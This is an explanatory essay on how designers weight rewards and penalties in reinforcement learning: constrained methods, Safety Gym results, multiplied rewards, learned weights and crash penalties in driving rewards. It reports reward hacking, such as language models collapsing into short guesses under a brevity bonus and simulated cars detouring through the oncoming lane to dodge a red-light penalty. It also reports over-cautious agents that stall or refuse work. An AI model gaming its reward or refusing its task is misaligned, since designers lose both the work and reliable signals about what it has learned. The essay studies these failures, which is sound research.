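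The KL penalty also pulls less strongly on a model that has almost stopped answering. Let q be the model's probability of answering and q₀ its probability at the start. For a small change in the log-odds of answering, ln(q/(1 − q)), the pull towards the starting model is

weight × q(1 − q) × [ln(q₀/(1 − q₀)) − ln(q/(1 − q))]

With q₀ = 0.88, the pull is about 0.5 times the weight when q = 0.5, but 0.009 times the weight when q = 0.001. The pull is more than 50 times weaker in the second case, even though the model is much further from its starting point. The reward's effect on the log-odds contains the same factor q(1 − q), so it also shrinks, and the model can stay near total abstention for a long time.

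Averaging over the starting model's responses instead would prevent this. The starting model usually answers, so the penalty would grow without limit as the trained model's probability of answering approached zero.

Li and colleagues tried KL weights of 0.01 and 1 with their brevity and negative-answer bonuses. At 0.01, both models still collapsed with either bonus. At 1, neither collapsed, but neither learned much mathematics. With the brevity bonus, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 6.8 to 7.3 per cent, compared with 31.0 per cent after training on correctness alone. The larger model's accuracy rose from 4.9 to 5.4 per cent, compared with 50.3 per cent after training on correctness alone.

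## What can replace a fixed weight?

A designer who finds a KL weight of 0.01 too small and a weight of 1 too large, as Li and colleagues did, can try values in between. Alternatively, the designer can use one of several methods that don't require setting the weight by hand, but each requires the designer to specify something else instead.

### Limiting the cost

Constrained reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest task return among those that keep a cost within a limit:

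maximise T, subject to C ≤ d

Here C is the policy's average cost before any weighting, and d is the limit. The designer of a delivery robot might allow it 3 units of energy per episode, without having to decide how many deliveries a unit of energy is worth. Ray, Achiam and Amodei argued in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) that limits suit safety because there is usually a point beyond which lowering the cost doesn't make a system meaningfully safer. A weighted penalty keeps pushing the cost down past that point, which can make an agent too cautious.

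Many algorithms for this problem still use a weight but adjust it during training. Mathematicians call such a weight a Lagrange multiplier. After each round of training, the program measures the cost and sets

new weight = max(0, w + η × (C − d))

where η is a step size. The weight rises while the cost exceeds the limit and falls while the cost is below it, but never drops below zero.

Take the three policies from before, with a task return and cost of 0 and 0 for idle, 4 and 3 for careful, and 10 and 5 for fast. The limit is 3, the step size is 0.3 and the weight starts at 1. A perfect optimiser picks the best policy at each weight:

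| Update | Weight | Best policy | Cost minus limit | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | fast | +2 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 1.6 | fast | +2 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 2.2 | idle | −3 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 1.3 | fast | +2 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 1.9 | fast | +2 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 2.5 | idle | −3 | 1.6 |

The weight is now back at 1.6, and the last five rows repeat forever. The agent is fast in three of them and idle in two, so its average cost is 3 and its average task return is 6. No policy or mixture of policies within the cost limit earns more, and the careful policy earns only 4.

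The weight swings around the break-even weight of 2, so a constraint can reach the 60/40 mixture, which no fixed weight reliably gives. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) note in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that the best policy under a constraint may have to be random, whereas an ordinary reward always has at least one best policy that is deterministic.

But the designer may not want this outcome, because the robot meets the limit only on average and exceeds it whenever it runs fast.

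A limit of 3 units of energy in every episode rules out the fast policy and selects the careful one. The designer can impose this limit with a penalty of 1 for any episode that uses more than 3 units. The careful policy then incurs no penalty and is the best policy at every fixed weight above 6. No weight makes idling better, so changing what the penalty measures solves the problem here. The agent must, however, observe how much energy it has used so far. If energy use also depends on chance, even a careful robot will sometimes exceed the limit, and a high enough weight could make it stall again.

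Ray and colleagues list other kinds of limit, including one on the probability of a bad episode and one on the expected cost in each state. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is about limits for each state.

### How a limit can stall an agent

The weight depends on past costs, so it can stay high after the cost has come down. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) describes how this makes training oscillate and overshoot the limit. To damp the swings, the paper borrows a method from control engineering that adjusts the weight using the current excess and how fast the cost is changing, as well as the running total of past excesses.

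A limit can also take away practice an agent needs. Suppose a beginner's walk has a task return of 4 and a cost of 8, so its break-even weight is 0.5. With the same limit and step size, and a weight that starts at 0, the first update raises the weight to 1.5 and the robot stands still. The next two updates lower the weight to 0.6 and then 0, and the robot walks again, so it practises in only one round out of three. A real learner may not start walking again if its actions have lost their variety by then.

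With a limit of 0, the weight can never fall, because no cost is below zero. The first update in this example raises it to 2.4. At that weight, even the fast policy, which has a break-even weight of 2, is worse than standing still. Standing still has a cost of 0, exactly at the limit, so the weight stays at 2.4.

Designers use a limit of 0 when they want to rule out accidents altogether. *SB-TRPO* (2025) sets this limit for all ten existing methods in its comparison. It counts a method's safety result as the best only if the method also earns a positive reward, which guards against rewarding a stall.

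If even standing still violates the limit, the weight keeps growing. Roy and colleagues tested this by requiring an agent never to touch the ground. After 7.5 million steps they replaced this impossible requirement with a feasible one, but the growing weight had already made the agent's value estimates diverge, and its performance collapsed.

Their remedy was to make the weights on the task reward and all the costs sum to 1. The task reward and each cost have a score z, and each weight is proportional to e^z. A cost's score rises while the agent breaks that cost's limit. This kept training stable, but it can leave very little weight for the task. If the task's score is 0 and five costs each have a score of 3, the task reward gets about 1 per cent of the total weight.

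Work such as *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) also uses limits when training language models. GRPO's division by the standard deviation could interfere with these limits. If a program adds the weighted cost to the task reward before dividing, raising the weight has no effect in groups where every answer fails at the task.

### Safety Gym

Ray and colleagues built Safety Gym to test constrained methods. A simulated robot has to reach goals, press buttons or push a box while avoiding hazards such as fragile vases and moving obstacles. The robots are Point, which turns and drives; Car, which has two driven wheels; and Doggo, which has four legs. Each step with an unsafe contact has a cost of 1, and the limit was a total of 25 per episode of 1,000 steps.

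The table gives averages over three runs in each environment. Return and excess cost are relative to PPO, which ignored the costs. An excess cost of 0 means the agent stayed within the limit.

| Method | Return, all 18 environments | Excess cost, all 18 | Return, Doggo | Excess cost, Doggo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| PPO with a learned weight | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.0 | 0.021 |
| TRPO with a learned weight | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.054 | 0.019 |
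| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.552 | 1.065 |

Constrained policy optimization (CPO) calculates a new penalty weight from scratch at every update. It is a version of TRPO, an algorithm related to PPO. CPO earned more reward than the methods with a learned weight, but mostly by breaking the limit.

The mixing argument gives a rough idea of the return that was possible within the limit, which is a fairer target than PPO's return for a robot that has to obey it. Suppose PPO's Doggo had a cost of 100 per episode and a motionless one had none. Running PPO's policy in a quarter of episodes and standing still in the rest would meet the limit on average and earn a return of 0.25. The return of 0.0 therefore looks like a failure of learning. Ray and colleagues say that constrained methods struggled to learn safe walking, though ordinary methods could make Doggo walk. The robots were not necessarily motionless,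 since some still exceeded the limit at the end of training.

### Requiring success as well

Roy and colleagues compared fixed weights with limits in a navigation task for video games. The agent had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90 per cent of the time, staying out of lava 99 per cent of the time and keeping some energy 99 per cent of the time. They tried every combination of seven penalty weights for each requirement, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward.

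| Requirements | Training runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Looking at the marker | 7 | all met the requirement, and many did the task well |
| Looking, avoiding lava | 49 | 2 met both and did the task well |
| Looking, avoiding lava, keeping energy | 343 | none met all three and did the task well |

Roy and colleagues then used limits with learned weights. Each cost was 1 when the agent broke a requirement and 0 otherwise, so the limit was the share of time the agent was allowed to break it. This makes limits easier to choose. They point out that for other kinds of cost, researchers have had to train an unconstrained agent first to find a sensible range of limits.

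The agent solved the task under each of five requirements separately. Under all five at once, it met every requirement but failed completely at the task. It had settled on a trivial behaviour that was hard to leave without breaking a limit.

Adding a sixth requirement, to reach the goal in 99 per cent of episodes, fixed this. An idle agent violates that requirement, so the weight on success keeps rising until the agent starts trying to reach the goal. In the final version, the task reward had either its own weight or the weight on success, whichever was larger. If all six requirements had a score of 3, this would raise the task reward's share from about 0.8 to 16.5 per cent. The agent learned much faster, probably because the task reward is also given for progress towards the goal.

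The comparison with fixed weights isn't entirely even. Each run in the search lasted 3 million steps, while the agents with five requirements trained for 10 million. A finer search might also have found a good combination of three weights, but it would have needed even more runs, and the number of runs grows sevenfold with each new requirement.

Two other studies compared constrained methods with fixed penalties. In *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024), learned weights led to fewer and smaller violations than small or large fixed weights. The controller broke its limits at first, while it learned to follow the demand for power, then stayed within them as the weights grew. A learned weight can therefore act like a reward curriculum whose timing depends on the violations. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2023),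 CPO broke a limit less often than TRPO with a penalty but learned more slowly. Both methods succeeded at least 95 per cent of the time after training, so neither had stalled.

### Multiplying the rewards

Margolis and Agrawal (2022), in *Walk These Ways*, worried that penalties could lead a four-legged robot to abandon its task or end the episode early. They adopted a formula from earlier work that multiplies the task reward instead of subtracting from it:

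reward = task reward × e^(−c × penalties)

with c = 0.02. If the task reward is 1, penalties of 10, 50 and 100 reduce it to 0.82, 0.37 and 0.14. Subtracting 0.02 times the penalties would leave 0.8, 0 and −1. The product stays positive, so a robot that is making progress never gains by ending the episode.

This also removes the trap in Mountain Car. The reward would be zero until the car reached the flag, no matter how it pushed, so nothing would teach it to stop pushing. It would still have to find the flag by exploring.

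A robot that earns some task reward by standing still can still stall. Under the tracking reward used for the Solo12 robot, standing still at a commanded speed of v earns e^(−v²). If standing incurs no penalties, a robot that walks at exactly the right speed earns more only when

c × penalties < v²

With c = 0.02, the walking robot's penalties must be below 50 per step at 1 metre per second and below 12.5 at half that speed, so the designer still has to choose c with some care.

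Multiplying also fails if the task reward is negative. A factor of 0.37 turns a reward of −1 into −0.37, so the agent would gain by incurring penalties. Another problem is that some penalties should make an agent choose not to act, and a multiplied penalty can't do that. Knox's car crashes on one trip in ten, but a multiplied crash penalty could never make staying parked the better choice, because a crash could at worst reduce that trip's reward to zero.

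### Ranking the rewards

A designer can also put the rewards in strict order of priority. The agent maximises the first reward and uses the second only to choose among policies that are equally good on the first. Researchers call this a lexicographic method, because dictionaries order words the same way, by the first letter and then by the second.

With the three policies above, putting the task first selects fast, and putting the cost first selects idle. Putting the cost first will always stall the agent if acting always has a cost. If the task comes first, the cost will rarely affect which policy is chosen, because two policies almost never have exactly the same task return.

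Adding a tolerance makes the method more useful. If the designer accepts any task return of at least 4 and then minimises the cost, the careful policy beats the fast one. But a robot that is fast in 40 per cent of episodes and idle in the rest also averages a task return of 4, and its average cost is 2, compared with 3 for the careful policy. The designer would have to rule out such mixtures to get the careful policy. A tolerance works like a constraint in reverse, setting a minimum task return instead of a maximum cost.

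### Letting a program choose the weights

*Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) trains the weights as well as the policy. A network assigns a weight to the shaping reward for each action in each state. The policy learns from the task reward plus the weighted shaping reward. An outer loop estimates how changing the weights would have changed the policy, then adjusts the weights to increase the task reward alone. If the shaping reward encourages an action that leads to a better task return, its weight goes up.

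In one test on a version of Cart Pole, the task reward was −1 if the pole fell, and a hint gave the agent 0.1 for pushing the cart towards the side where the pole was leaning. Hu and colleagues report that their method made full use of helpful hints, learned to ignore harmful ones, and sometimes turned a harmful hint into a useful one. It can do this because the weight on a hint can be negative.

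Using an outer loop to adjust the weight for higher task reward suits hints, because they matter only if they improve that reward. It doesn't suit an energy penalty when the designer cares about energy use itself, because the outer loop would lower the penalty's weight whenever this helped the task. To prevent that, the designer would have to include energy in the outer loop's reward, with its own weight. The method also needs some task reward to learn from. In Mountain Car, the outer loop would have no basis for comparing weights until the car first reached the flag. And as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* notes, the method adds another level of optimisation to training.

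Language models can also propose the weights. *SUN* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for teaching robot arms tasks such as opening a drawer. A model first writes a program that defines the stages of the task, and the system tests this program in simulation. The model can then change the weights on different parts of the reward based on how training is going, but it can't change the task definition. If the success rate falls below a set fraction of its best value, the system stops the run and the model proposes new settings.

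The resulting policies succeeded 82 per cent of the time on average across nine tasks. This doesn't show how much the choice of weights helped, because other parts of the system also protect against stalling. The robot starts with a policy trained on successful demonstrations and learns only limited corrections to it, so it still does the task if it makes no corrections.

A simpler approach adjusts the weights by formula. *JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to judge other models' answers, with separate rewards for a correct verdict, good discussion, efficiency and the right format. Each reward's weight rises quickly while the reward's average is below its target and falls slowly once the average is above it. For example, the model learned the format within about 50 steps, so training could then concentrate on the verdict.

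This is similar to a Lagrangian update with a minimum instead of a maximum. Upper and lower bounds keep any weight from growing without limit or disappearing. Qian and colleagues report that adaptive weights worked better than fixed ones. But a target that no good answer can reach would still push its weight to the upper bound. If the reward were for brevity, a weight that high could bring back the guessing that Li and colleagues found.

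### Letting a person choose afterwards

Designers can train several policies, see what each one does, and then choose among them, rejecting any that stand still. This avoids settling on one compromise before training. Multi-objective reinforcement learning, which Freitag and colleagues distinguish from their own work, typically looks for a set of policies on the Pareto front.

The set of policies may not contain the one the person wants. If each policy comes from a different fixed weight, the careful robot's policy will be missing, because it is not on the convex hull. Some of the learners may also have stalled. Roy and colleagues' 343 agents were in effect a set of this kind, and none was good enough to use.

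Margolis and Agrawal trained a single policy that a person can adjust while the robot is running. Its inputs include eight settings, such as stepping frequency, body height and how high the feet swing. During training, the robot received commands with many different settings and earned more reward for matching them. It trained only on flat ground, but an operator could then adapt it to other conditions. The robot needed quick steps to sprint on slippery ground and slow steps with a high foot swing to climb stairs, so a fixed style would have failed in one place or the other.

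The designer still had to choose weights for the rewards that taught the robot to follow these settings. The rewards also had to be compatible with the task. For example, rewarding the robot for keeping its left and right feet a constant distance apart would have penalised it for turning fast, so Margolis and Agrawal made the feet's target positions depend on the robot's movement.

### Comparing the methods

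| Method | What the designer supplies | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on average cost | a limit and a step size | a limit that is too low can stall the agent |
| Limits plus required success | limits and a success rate | no policy may be able to meet them all |
| Multiplied rewards | the strength of the factor | if it is too strong, standing still can earn more |
| Strict priority | an order and perhaps a tolerance | putting the cost first stalls the agent |
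| Weights learned in an outer loop | a reward that covers everything wanted | the agent ignores anything left out |
| Weights proposed by a language model | a fixed test of success | the model may propose poor weights, and each retry takes more training |
| Weights adapted by formula | a target and bounds for each reward | an unreachable target pushes its weight to the upper bound |
| Set of policies | a range of weights or styles, and a person to choose | the policy the person wants may be missing |

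The evidence for replacing fixed weights is strongest for limits, because Roy and colleagues searched hundreds of weight combinations. Their results also suggest that a limit is worth the trouble when a requirement conflicts with the task. With one requirement that hardly interfered with the task, many of the seven fixed weights worked well, so a short search was enough. Fixed weights became hard to choose when a second requirement conflicted with the task. Constrained methods also had fewer violations in the studies of power plants and robot hands, but those studies compared them with only a few fixed penalties. Margolis and Agrawal give a reason to expect fewer stalls with multiplied rewards, but they don't compare them directly with a weighted sum.

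## What does a weight say about what the designer wants?

Every crash penalty implies a crash rate at which driving and staying parked earn the same return. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) calculate this rate to check whether a reward matches what people want. They compare a car that reaches its destination, a car that crashes halfway there, and a car that stays parked. They assume that anyone with a stake in the outcome would rather leave the car parked than have it drive and be certain to crash.

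As in the earlier example of a car, suppose a successful trip has a return of 10 and staying parked has a return of 0, but let the trip with the crash have a return of −90. If the car succeeds with probability p and otherwise crashes, driving and parking are equally good when

0 = 10p − 90(1 − p)

This gives p = 0.9, or nine successful trips for every crash. Knox and colleagues call this p the indifference point. If each trip is 10 km, the car covers 90 km on the nine successful trips and another 5 km before the crash, so it crashes once every 95 km. Under this reward, any car that crashes less often than that earns more by driving than by staying parked.

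In general,

successful trips per crash = (parked return − crash return) / (success return − parked return)

The break-even weight comes from the same comparison, with the behaviour fixed and the weight unknown. Here we know the weight and solve for how well the car must drive.

A person who would accept one crash per million kilometres needs almost 100,000 successful trips for each crash. If each successful trip earns a reward of 10, a crash must have a return of almost −1,000,000, although −90 may have seemed severe enough.

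Penalizing the car for standing still makes driving the better option even at a higher crash rate. If staying parked has a return of −10 instead of 0, the formula gives (−10 + 90)/(10 + 10) = 4 successful trips per crash, or one crash every 45 km. Engineers have used such penalties to get robots moving, but in a car this one would roughly double the crash rate at which driving beats parking. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists a penalty of 3.5 for unnecessary idling and a base penalty of 5 for a collision. If the idling penalty applied at every time step, two steps of idling would add up to more than the base penalty for a collision.

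### What published driving rewards imply

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten of them closely, writing to the researchers for missing details. They could estimate all three undiscounted returns for nine of the ten. Seven of the nine rewards gave the crash a higher return than staying parked. The table shows two of those seven and the two that ranked the outcomes correctly.

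| What the reward was for | Parked | Crash halfway | Success | Km per crash at indifference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City driving in the CARLA simulator | 0 | 501 | 1,003 | none, since crashing beats parking |
| Choosing speeds and lanes | −3,711 | 175 | 550 | none, since crashing beats parking |
| Crossing an intersection | −1 | −10.1 | 0.8 | 0.11 |
| Driving through a crowd | −120 | −2,342 | −31 | 1.02 |

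(For the crash in the crowd, Knox and colleagues print −516, which leaves out the part of the penalty that depends on speed. Their result of 1.02 km uses the full value.)

The CARLA reward gives 1 for every metre of progress and subtracts only 0.00002 for the maximum collision damage. With that reward for progress, a designer willing to accept one crash per million kilometres would need a crash return of about −1 billion. In the second row, the parked car does badly mainly because it loses reward every second for not travelling at the desired speed.

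Any penalty on every step can make a deliberate crash worthwhile for a car waiting in traffic. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) gives the example of a car waiting behind an obstacle. Under one of the rewards that Knox and colleagues surveyed, waiting more than ten seconds loses more reward than the collision penalty takes away.

All nine rewards favored driving over parking even for a car that crashed more often than a drunk teenager. Knox and colleagues estimated the teenager's crash rate by multiplying the rate for American drivers aged 16 and 17 by 37, to account for the added risk from alcohol. Under the strictest reward, driving was still better than parking for a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as the teenager. The comparison is rough, because the human figures count only crashes reported to the police, and one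 of the nine rewards was for a racing game. But even a hundredfold error in the estimate would not change the result for any of the nine rewards.

A trained car may crash much less often than a lenient indifference point would allow, because it may have a safer way to drive. Suppose the car in the first example could avoid all crashes by driving more slowly, which would lower the return for a trip from 10 to 9. Driving fast earns 10 − 100q on average, where q is the chance of a crash. Slowing down is therefore better than driving fast once q exceeds 1 per cent, while parking is better than driving fast only once q exceeds 10 per cent.

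In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained simulated cars with a shared policy to drive among each other, using a reward that illustrates the difference. A car earns 0.25 for each waypoint, and waypoints are about five seconds apart. At the highest penalty setting, a collision at 10 metres per second subtracts 2, the value of eight waypoints. Leaving out the smaller terms, a car earns more by driving than by parking if it crashes less than about once every 40 seconds. Yet Sisask and colleagues report that Gigaflow, the earlier system they based their reward on, drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents. If Gigaflow's weights were similar, its cars drove far more safely than they needed to for driving to earn more than parking.

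Knox and colleagues' test is therefore more useful for judging a reward as a standard of performance than for predicting what an agent will learn from it. A company that used such a reward to decide whether a car was ready for the road could approve a very dangerous car.

### Would a realistic crash penalty leave the learner parked?

Even with a moderate crash penalty, a beginner that crashes on half its trips would lose reward by driving. Knox and colleagues raise this as an objection to their own test, since the learner could correctly estimate that driving loses reward at its skill level and then settle on not moving. The table shows the largest penalty at which driving still earns more than parking, if a successful trip earns 10 and a crash brings only the penalty.

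| Trips that end in a crash | Largest penalty at which driving is better |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 10 |
| 1 in 10 | 90 |
| 1 in 100 | 990 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 999,990 |

They reply that the right-hand column depends on the learner's current skill, while the harm done by a crash does not. They would set the true weight by how much risk people accept, but start training with a smaller one and raise it towards the true weight as the driving improves. The lower weight is a temporary aid to learning, like the reward curricula that got robots walking. They also suggest starting from a policy that already drives well.

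*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) supports the worry behind the objection. If, early in training, an agent is much more likely to hit something than to reach its goal, its value estimates can become too low, and training then makes actions such as accelerating less likely. The paper recommends giving agents enough positive rewards early on.

The end of the schedule may be harder than the beginning. Each tenfold increase in the penalty requires the crash rate to fall about tenfold, which leaves the learner with fewer crashes to learn from. At one crash per million kilometres, it would need to drive 10 million kilometres to experience ten. A simulator can provide that much driving. One of Sisask and colleagues' models trained on 630 years of simulated driving, which would be about 166 million kilometres at an average of 30 km/h. As with the walking robots, though,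 no schedule helps if the best policy still does too badly at the final weight.

As an alternative to raising the weight over time, Sisask and colleagues gave each simulated car its own random weights, including a collision weight between 0 and 1, and fed them to the policy as inputs. The policy therefore practised reckless and careful driving at the same time. For testing, they set every weight to its maximum. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) also randomizes the weights for each agent in training and fixes them afterwards.

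At the maximum weights, Sisask and colleagues' cars still drove, but they got stuck in 17 per cent of scenarios. Some had pulled out to overtake and met an oncoming car, and both cars had braked without giving way. Others stopped in the middle of tight turns, possibly because the training map had no similar turns. Sisask and colleagues do not attribute either problem to the collision penalty. But that penalty was worth only about 40 seconds of driving, so the result doesn't show what would happen with a penalty thousands of times larger.

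Two other studies changed the penalty directly. One of them, *Learning-based Autonomous Oversteer Control and Collision Avoidance* (2025), trained a car to recover from a skid without hitting anything, which it did 81.8 per cent of the time with the original weights. Raising the safety weight to 1.2 lowered the success rate, and the paper suggests that the car became too cautious. Lowering the weight on progress also reduced success. With 100 test episodes per policy, chance could move a success rate by about 8 percentage points in either direction, so only a larger drop would be good evidence of over-caution.

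*Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) found that a larger penalty can also have too little effect. In a task that required steering past pillars, raising the collision penalty from 0.2 to 5 and then to 10, with ten training runs at each level, widened the gap between the agent and the pillars only partly and unreliably. A likely reason is that once the agent has stopped hitting the pillars, a collision penalty gives no extra reward for a wide gap. Adding a reward term based on an artificial potential field, a score that depends on position relative to the pillars, produced a safety margin in every run.

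These studies vary the weight, but none raises it as the agent gains skill until the weight matches the risk people accept, as in Knox and colleagues' schedule. That schedule is still plausible, mainly because similar ones have worked on robots, though with much smaller penalties.

### Weights chosen by trial and error

Crash penalties may be so low because of how researchers choose weights. All eight teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the weights or terms by hand until the agent learned to drive satisfactorily. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 experts, and 92 per cent had used trial and error for their most recent reward. If a car stays parked with a crash penalty of 1,000 but drives with a penalty of 10, a designer using trial and error will choose 10 whatever they think about crashes, so the weight reflects how badly the agent drove during tuning.

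A weight that suits one learner may not suit another. Booth and colleagues tested this in a gridworld where the agent tries to avoid being hungry for as many of its 200 steps as possible. It can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty. On each step it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty, and the water is in a different corner from the food. The reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

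They trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 such rewards and ranked the rewards by how well the agents fed themselves. The rankings at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 were almost uncorrelated (0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1). One reward gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Over 2,000 episodes, agents trained on it spent about 94,300 steps without hunger at a discount factor of 0.8, but about 12,600 at 0.99. Changing the learning algorithm also changed the ranking in most comparisons.

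In Booth and colleagues' study, 30 practitioners had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, and they tried about four rewards on average. Of the 22 who tried several and submitted one that was valid in at least the easiest layouts, 15 had passed over a reward that did much better with at least one standard algorithm. One of them replaced a reward that scored 138,092 under one algorithm with a reward that scored 1,031.

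Another participant wrote a reward that would make a perfect optimiser stall. It gave −1 for being both hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever, even though each number seems reasonable.

For example, when the food is nine steps away, walking there without getting thirsty earns 9 × 0.3 = 2.7. The agent can then eat for about ten steps before it gets thirsty, which earns 10, and the walk back loses 9. The whole trip earns 3.7 over 28 steps, or about 0.13 per step, compared with 0.3 per step for drinking. Trips on which the agent gets thirsty before it reaches the food earn even less.

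The layout also affected the results, with 83 per cent of the submitted rewards valid when food and water were in adjacent corners but only 47 per cent when they were in opposite corners. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) describes a similar problem in which a robot meets lava, terrain its designer had not considered. The reward gives lava an arbitrary value, so the robot may drive into it. Booth and colleagues take their results as support for that paper's approach, which treats a written reward as evidence about what the designer wants rather than as a complete statement of it.

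Knox and colleagues accept trial and error when a designer is tuning a shaping reward that is separate from the true reward, or revising the true reward after an agent's behaviour reveals that the reward measured the wrong thing. Lowering the true crash penalty because the car won't move fits neither case.

### Is a stall reward hacking?

An agent is reward hacking when it earns a high reward in a way the designer did not intend. Some cars in Sisask and colleagues' study did this at red lights. They were penalised for crossing a line that covered only the lane entering the intersection, so they went around it through the oncoming lane. These detours made up about 16 per cent of the 110 red-light violations the researchers examined. A larger penalty weight would only have made the detour more worthwhile.

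Sources disagree about whether a stall belongs in the same category. Freitag and colleagues include it, giving the example of a robot that saves energy by staying still and never learns its task. Google DeepMind (2020) uses the related term "specification gaming" for behaviour caused by a badly specified task rather than a flaw in the learning algorithm. Knox and colleagues think using either term unfairly blames the agent for optimising a flawed reward. In their account of the objection about crash penalties, the parked learner has correctly judged that it can't yet drive safely.

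Formal definitions compare the reward used in training, called the proxy, with the true reward, which measures what the designer wants. Li and colleagues restate one from Skalse and colleagues (2022), under which a proxy is hackable if it ranks at least one pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward. This is a property of the two rewards, so it can hold before any training. Li and colleagues' own definition is narrower and requires every best policy under the proxy to be worse on the true reward than some other policy.

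These definitions separate three kinds of stall:

| Stall | Example | Is it reward hacking? |
|---|---|---|
| The training reward favours idling, but the designer wants the task done | a walking robot with too large an energy penalty | yes, under Li and colleagues' definition |
| The training reward favours the task, but the learner doesn't find it | the car that stays in the valley in Mountain Car | no, although Freitag and colleagues' usage covers it |
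| The training reward is the true reward, and the learner's driving is too dangerous | a beginner with a realistic crash penalty | no, because the two rewards can't disagree |

Comparing the returns of an idle policy and a competent one distinguishes the first case from the second. To recognise the third, the designer also has to know whether they endorse the weight in the reward. The second and third cases can overlap. An unskilled agent may be right to stop driving at its present skill, but it is still stuck if it could have learned to drive safely.

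Earlier work on badly chosen weights focused mainly on proxies that measured the wrong thing or left something out. Li and colleagues put the 2022 study of misspecified rewards by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt in this group. In Li and colleagues' own brevity experiments, the failure came from combining two things a designer might want. They saw the same kind of collapse in both Llama and Qwen models.

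Whether such a collapse counts as hacking can depend on the designer's true weights. In Li and colleagues' simplified model, training with equal weights leads to short guesses. If the true reward is also a weighted sum, this is hacking only when

ρ × true weight on correctness > true weight on brevity

where ρ is the success rate of working through the problem, leaving aside the cases in which both strategies earn both rewards. Suppose ρ is 0.3 and correctness has a true weight of 1. A designer who values brevity at 0.1 has a model that is hacking the reward. A designer who really values brevity at 0.5 is getting the better of the two strategies, however odd the answers look. A model trained on the same reward would give the same answers to both designers.

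### Can one number carry several aims?

Silver and colleagues argued in *Reward is enough* that maximising a reward could be enough to produce the abilities associated with intelligence. Vamplew and colleagues replied with *Scalar reward is not enough* (a scalar is a single number). The practical question for someone choosing weights is whether they can settle the trade-offs between several aims in one number before training.

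Part of the difficulty comes from adding the aims together, and a different formula can fix that part. Knox and colleagues compare a taxi that always drops its passenger halfway with one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. If the reward is the fraction of the route completed, both average 0.5, but Knox and colleagues would rather use the taxi that cancels. A reward mainly for arriving would give that taxi the higher average, and it is still a single number. So is a reward that counts a trip as a success only if the car arrives without a collision. A weighted sum of progress and collisions can't express the requirement that the car both arrive and avoid collisions.

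Choosing units is a harder problem, because breaking the law can lead to fines, lost time or prison, and there is no obvious way to add these up or compare them with a passenger's fear when the car brakes late. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing everything in money. In 2020, the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one statistical death at $11.6 million. If a trip were worth $20 more to its passengers than staying at home, and deaths were the only harm, driving would break even at one death per 580,000 trips. People can dispute either dollar figure, but it is easier to see what they are disputing than with a weight of 0.00002 on collision damage.

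Knox and colleagues point out that choosing among policies after training suits aims whose importance changes, such as saving fuel, which matters more when fuel prices rise. But somebody still has to choose a policy before the car drives, and that choice implies a crash rate just as a weight does.

### Is too much caution the safer error?

A designer notices at once when a car stays parked, because it fails on its first trip, but can take much longer to notice that a car is dangerous. A car that crashes once every 2,000 km completes 199 out of 200 ten-kilometre trips, and it has about a 61 per cent chance of completing 100 such trips without a crash. To be 95 per cent confident that a car crashes less than once per 2,000 km, a tester needs about 6,000 km of driving without a crash. For a limit of once per million kilometres, the tester needs about 3 million km.

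Before a car goes on the road, a stall is usually the safer mistake. But a stall is also easy to see, so designers correct it. They lower the crash penalty until the car drives, and if the new penalty is too low, a short test gives them no reason to raise it. Repeated tuning will therefore tend to leave crash penalties too small, which fits what Knox and colleagues found in published rewards.

Once the car is on the road, stopping can itself be dangerous. Some of Sisask and colleagues' cars, for instance, stopped in the middle of a turn.

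Milder over-caution is also harder to notice than a stall. California requires companies to report collisions and how far their cars drive between disengagements, which occur when the automated system switches off or a safety driver takes over. Knox and colleagues note that such measures cover only the distance travelled and the number of bad events. A car that crept along at walking pace or refused every difficult trip could score very well on them. To detect this behaviour, a tester would also have to record journey times and refused trips.
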